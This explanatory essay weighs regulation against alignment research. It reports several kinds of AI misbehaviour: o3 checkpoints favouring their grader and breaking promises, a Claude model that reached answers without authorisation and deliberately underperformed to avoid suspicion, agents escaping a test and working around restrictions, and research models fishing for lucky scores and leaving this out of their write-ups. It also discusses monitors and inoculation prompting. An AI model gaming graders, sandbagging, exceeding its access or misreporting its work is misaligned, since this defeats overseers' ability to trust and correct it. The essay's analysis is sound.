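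The White House accord of September 2026 extends outside checks to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so the accord may change more at the other four. No Chinese developer has signed.

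British MPs have already found that they can demand little. The Commons business committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, and the company declined on 4 December. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), argued the same day, in a reply with the same title, that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the report but not withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

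## Where alignment researchers disagree, and what the evidence shows

Toon's measures mostly deal with careless or ill-intentioned people. Alignment researchers also worry that careful, law-abiding developers could build a system that pursues goals nobody chose.

### How careful developers get goals they did not choose

Training shifts a model's parameters towards whatever scored well, regardless of why it scored well. If two habits earn the same score on every training example, training does not favour the one the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two well-known examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An AI system that earned points for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been at that end. A medical system that seemed to spot pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise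 which hospital took the picture.

A system's "goal" here is only the result its behaviour keeps producing when circumstances change, so a machine can run past the coin without having feelings.

Developers could fix both of those systems with more varied examples, by moving the coin around or mixing up the hospitals. That may not work for what Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a program called the grader scores the model's answers. A capable model can learn to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that, whatever its developers or users want. As long as the grader scores correctly, such a model gives the same answers as one that does what its developers intend, so extra examples do not distinguish between the two.

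A reward-seeking model may also do well in safety tests, since a test is another kind of grader. If developers catch it misbehaving and train it to stop, they may only teach it which behaviour loses points in that situation. It may still misbehave when nobody is grading or when the grader is easy to fool. This can happen without bad data, a greedy company or a broken law, and it matters more as companies give AI agents longer tasks and people check less of the work.

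### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best defence of a view like Toon's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also describe AI as a tool that people can and should control. They expect it to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them.

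Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety can come from outside the model. Engineers already know how to work with parts they cannot fully trust. They give a program only the permissions it needs, record what it does, and make it shut down if something looks wrong. A bank can limit the harm a dishonest clerk does by requiring a second signature on large payments. Similarly, a model with odd goals could do little to pursue them if its power were limited.

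Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous faults to show up first in minor tasks, since a company is unlikely to put a system in charge of something important before it has handled small jobs well. They accept that models can deceive their testers. They treat this as an important engineering problem to work on before and after release, and do not think it makes control impossible.

This argument is a good answer to the fear of a sudden takeover, which would require somebody to have first given a system a great deal of power. It is weaker where it relies on a record of good behaviour, because a reward-seeking model would behave well for as long as people were checking. People also tend to loosen restrictions on a system that has served them well, and restrictions sometimes fail, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

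In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers from the literature behind fears of uncontrollable AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assumed that machines would become conscious without explaining how. Others gave dates or probabilities that nobody knows how to calculate. One argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another estimated that a certain type of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%.

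The review's most useful criticism is that almost none of these papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. They treated AI as something that grows by itself. Bareis and colleagues add that talk of all-powerful machines brings AI companies attention and value, and distracts regulators from harms happening now. They would rather study how companies and governments use AI today.

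Their criticism seriously weakens confident forecasts of doom, but it does much less to weaken the argument about training, which doesn't depend on a date, a probability or a conscious machine. They searched in September 2024 for papers on subjects such as existential risk and human extinction, so they were unlikely to find much laboratory work on what models learn from their graders. Højmark and colleagues' experiment came after that search.

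### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model is reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. Asking the model to choose between the grader and the user can't show this, because a capable model may recognise the question as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer.

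Researchers used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, about how different parties like computer code to look. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks.

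Suppose a model uses double quotation marks in 70% of tasks when it believes the grader prefers them and users don't, but in 20% when it believes the reverse. The measured gap is 70 minus 20, or 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the code runs, so a model has little other reason to change it.

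The researchers needed two parties with opposite preferences because a simpler test, which gave a model documents about one party at a time, had failed. In that test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law preferred a certain style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. With two parties in conflict, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was pleasing on a set of short programming tasks.

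Højmark and colleagues then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later copies sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties. Further training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

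In another test, of honesty, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete its task. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty therefore multiplied the number of broken promises per promise kept by about two in the earlier copy and by nearly 70 in the late one.

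The late copy was already breaking the promise at close to the higher rate before it trained on any of the documents. The researchers had not taught it to be dishonest. It became mostly honest when it learned that honesty would score well, which suggests its honesty depended on the score.

This is good evidence against the idea that designing a method gives people control of the result. People designed every part of o3's training, and the model still became more inclined to follow its grader over its developers. But Toon could fairly point out that whoever sets the grader has strong influence over such a model, since changing what it believed about the grader cut the broken promises by about 90%. Unfortunately, that influence depends on the model expecting a grader that can tell good work from bad.

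Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released, and only on coding tasks, where they expected reward-seeking to be strongest. The trend also varied from test to test. The researchers cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party.

Other models have shown similar behaviour without fictional documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Such behaviour is a problem for developers whether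 or not reward-seeking causes it.

### How far AI is speeding up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI taking over the work of improving AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The researchers used a recent method invented by humans for comparison, which neither model had seen and in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

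Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for this, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models whose training data probably included the human method, also failed to match its results, so the models evidently had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

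Sol and Fable 5 also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to do well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably an attempt to raise the score by cheating, but can't say how much confusion contributed. Either way, people had to check everything, which reduced the benefit of using AI. An intelligence explosion would be slower if the AIs doing research were untrustworthy, but their untrustworthiness would still be a concern.

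Epoch's test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models have been improving exceptionally fast. AI can also greatly speed up research without inventing anything, by writing code and running experiments for human researchers. People disagree about how much it does this, even within Google DeepMind.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speedup in AI research as a whole. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. These findings are consistent because faster coding speeds up only part of a project. If coding takes a third of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project becomes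 only about 1.4 times as fast.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own and said humans would keep overseeing it.

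The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so he may have been describing progress made after the October report. He may also have been counting any substantial help from AI, while the report addressed whether the whole process had sped up. The report's question is more useful for judging Good's argument, and a company chief has reasons to sound impressive in a newspaper interview.

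METR's evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations.

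METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a smaller but cleaner test. Two researchers randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took the Opus group eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one narrow task with a clear measure of success, the kind of task where AI helps most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such measurements are also becoming more difficult.

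Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR's range for the acceleration is too wide to support that date, since it includes 1.1 times, which would hardly be noticeable. But Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, which counts against Toon's view that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. For now, AI helps human researchers a great deal but is a poor replacement for them.

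### A model that pleases its grader

Suppose a careful company trains a model to write payroll software. It uses licensed, well-documented data, and inspectors find no planted material. During training, the grader gives each program a high score if it passes a set of automatic checks, so the model learns to write whatever passes them. At first this is no different from writing good software. Then a customer with only a few checks asks for a change to the overtime rules, and the model writes a program that passes all the customer's checks but underpays the night shift.

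The duty Toon proposes, to "first do no harm", would not have prevented this, because nobody at the company meant or expected any harm. His demand for robust, unbiased training data would not have helped either, since the fault came from the scoring. After the night shift had lost money, holding the company responsible would give it a reason to compensate the workers and look for the cause, and an accident investigator could warn other developers.

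Alignment methods could reveal the problem earlier. The company could run Højmark and colleagues' test on copies of the model saved during training to see whether it was becoming more sensitive to the grader. It could also improve the grader, for instance by having programmers inspect some of the work that passed. Some researchers look inside the model for signs that it is attending to the grader. Højmark and colleagues report that one monitor of this kind detected such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

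None of these methods fully solves the problem. Even with a better grader, the model may still be aiming for a high grade instead of good work. Developers can also tell the model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to cheat more generally. Højmark and colleagues say this technique, called inoculation prompting, helps only partly and can still have unwanted effects. The customer therefore also needs protection of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as an accountant who compares the new payroll with the old one before anyone gets paid.

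### A person who makes a deepfake

Suppose a man asks an obedient model for a video of his local headteacher making racist remarks, and posts it online. This is misuse, meaning harm done by a person who uses an AI system for bad ends. Toon's approach suits this kind of harm well. He would make the deepfake illegal, which would let the police pursue the man and give the headteacher a stronger case for having the video taken down. The duties he would place on deployers could also make the company offering the video tool take complaints seriously and cut off repeat offenders.

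Alignment helps if the developer does not want its model to make such videos. The developer can train the model to refuse, so that it follows the developer's intent over the user's request. But users find ways round refusals, and someone who can download and retrain the model may remove them. The request alone also doesn't show whether the person in the video has agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about persuasive emails, which a model may be writing for an honest marketing campaign or for a fraud.

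If the developer is selling a tool for humiliating people, better alignment increases the harm because the tool will humiliate them more reliably. In that case, only law or public pressure on the developer will help.

The two problems can also occur together. If a video model has learned to refuse only because refusals score well, it may stop refusing when a request looks unlike anything its grader would check. A ban on deepfakes would still apply to the man who posted the result, but the developer would also have an alignment problem.

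### What independent testers would need

Toon concedes that "there are methods that can help" an AI system control itself, and Højmark and colleagues' test is the kind of tool he wants independent institutions to encourage. Alignment researchers also want independent testing, so it is the easiest point for the two approaches to agree on.

They would still have to agree on what testers may see. A tester with access only to a finished product can check whether it makes deepfakes on request, but could not repeat the o3 experiment, which required copies of the model from several stages of training, permission to retrain them on false documents, and enough computing power to run them thousands of times. OpenAI could provide all this because its own researchers took part.
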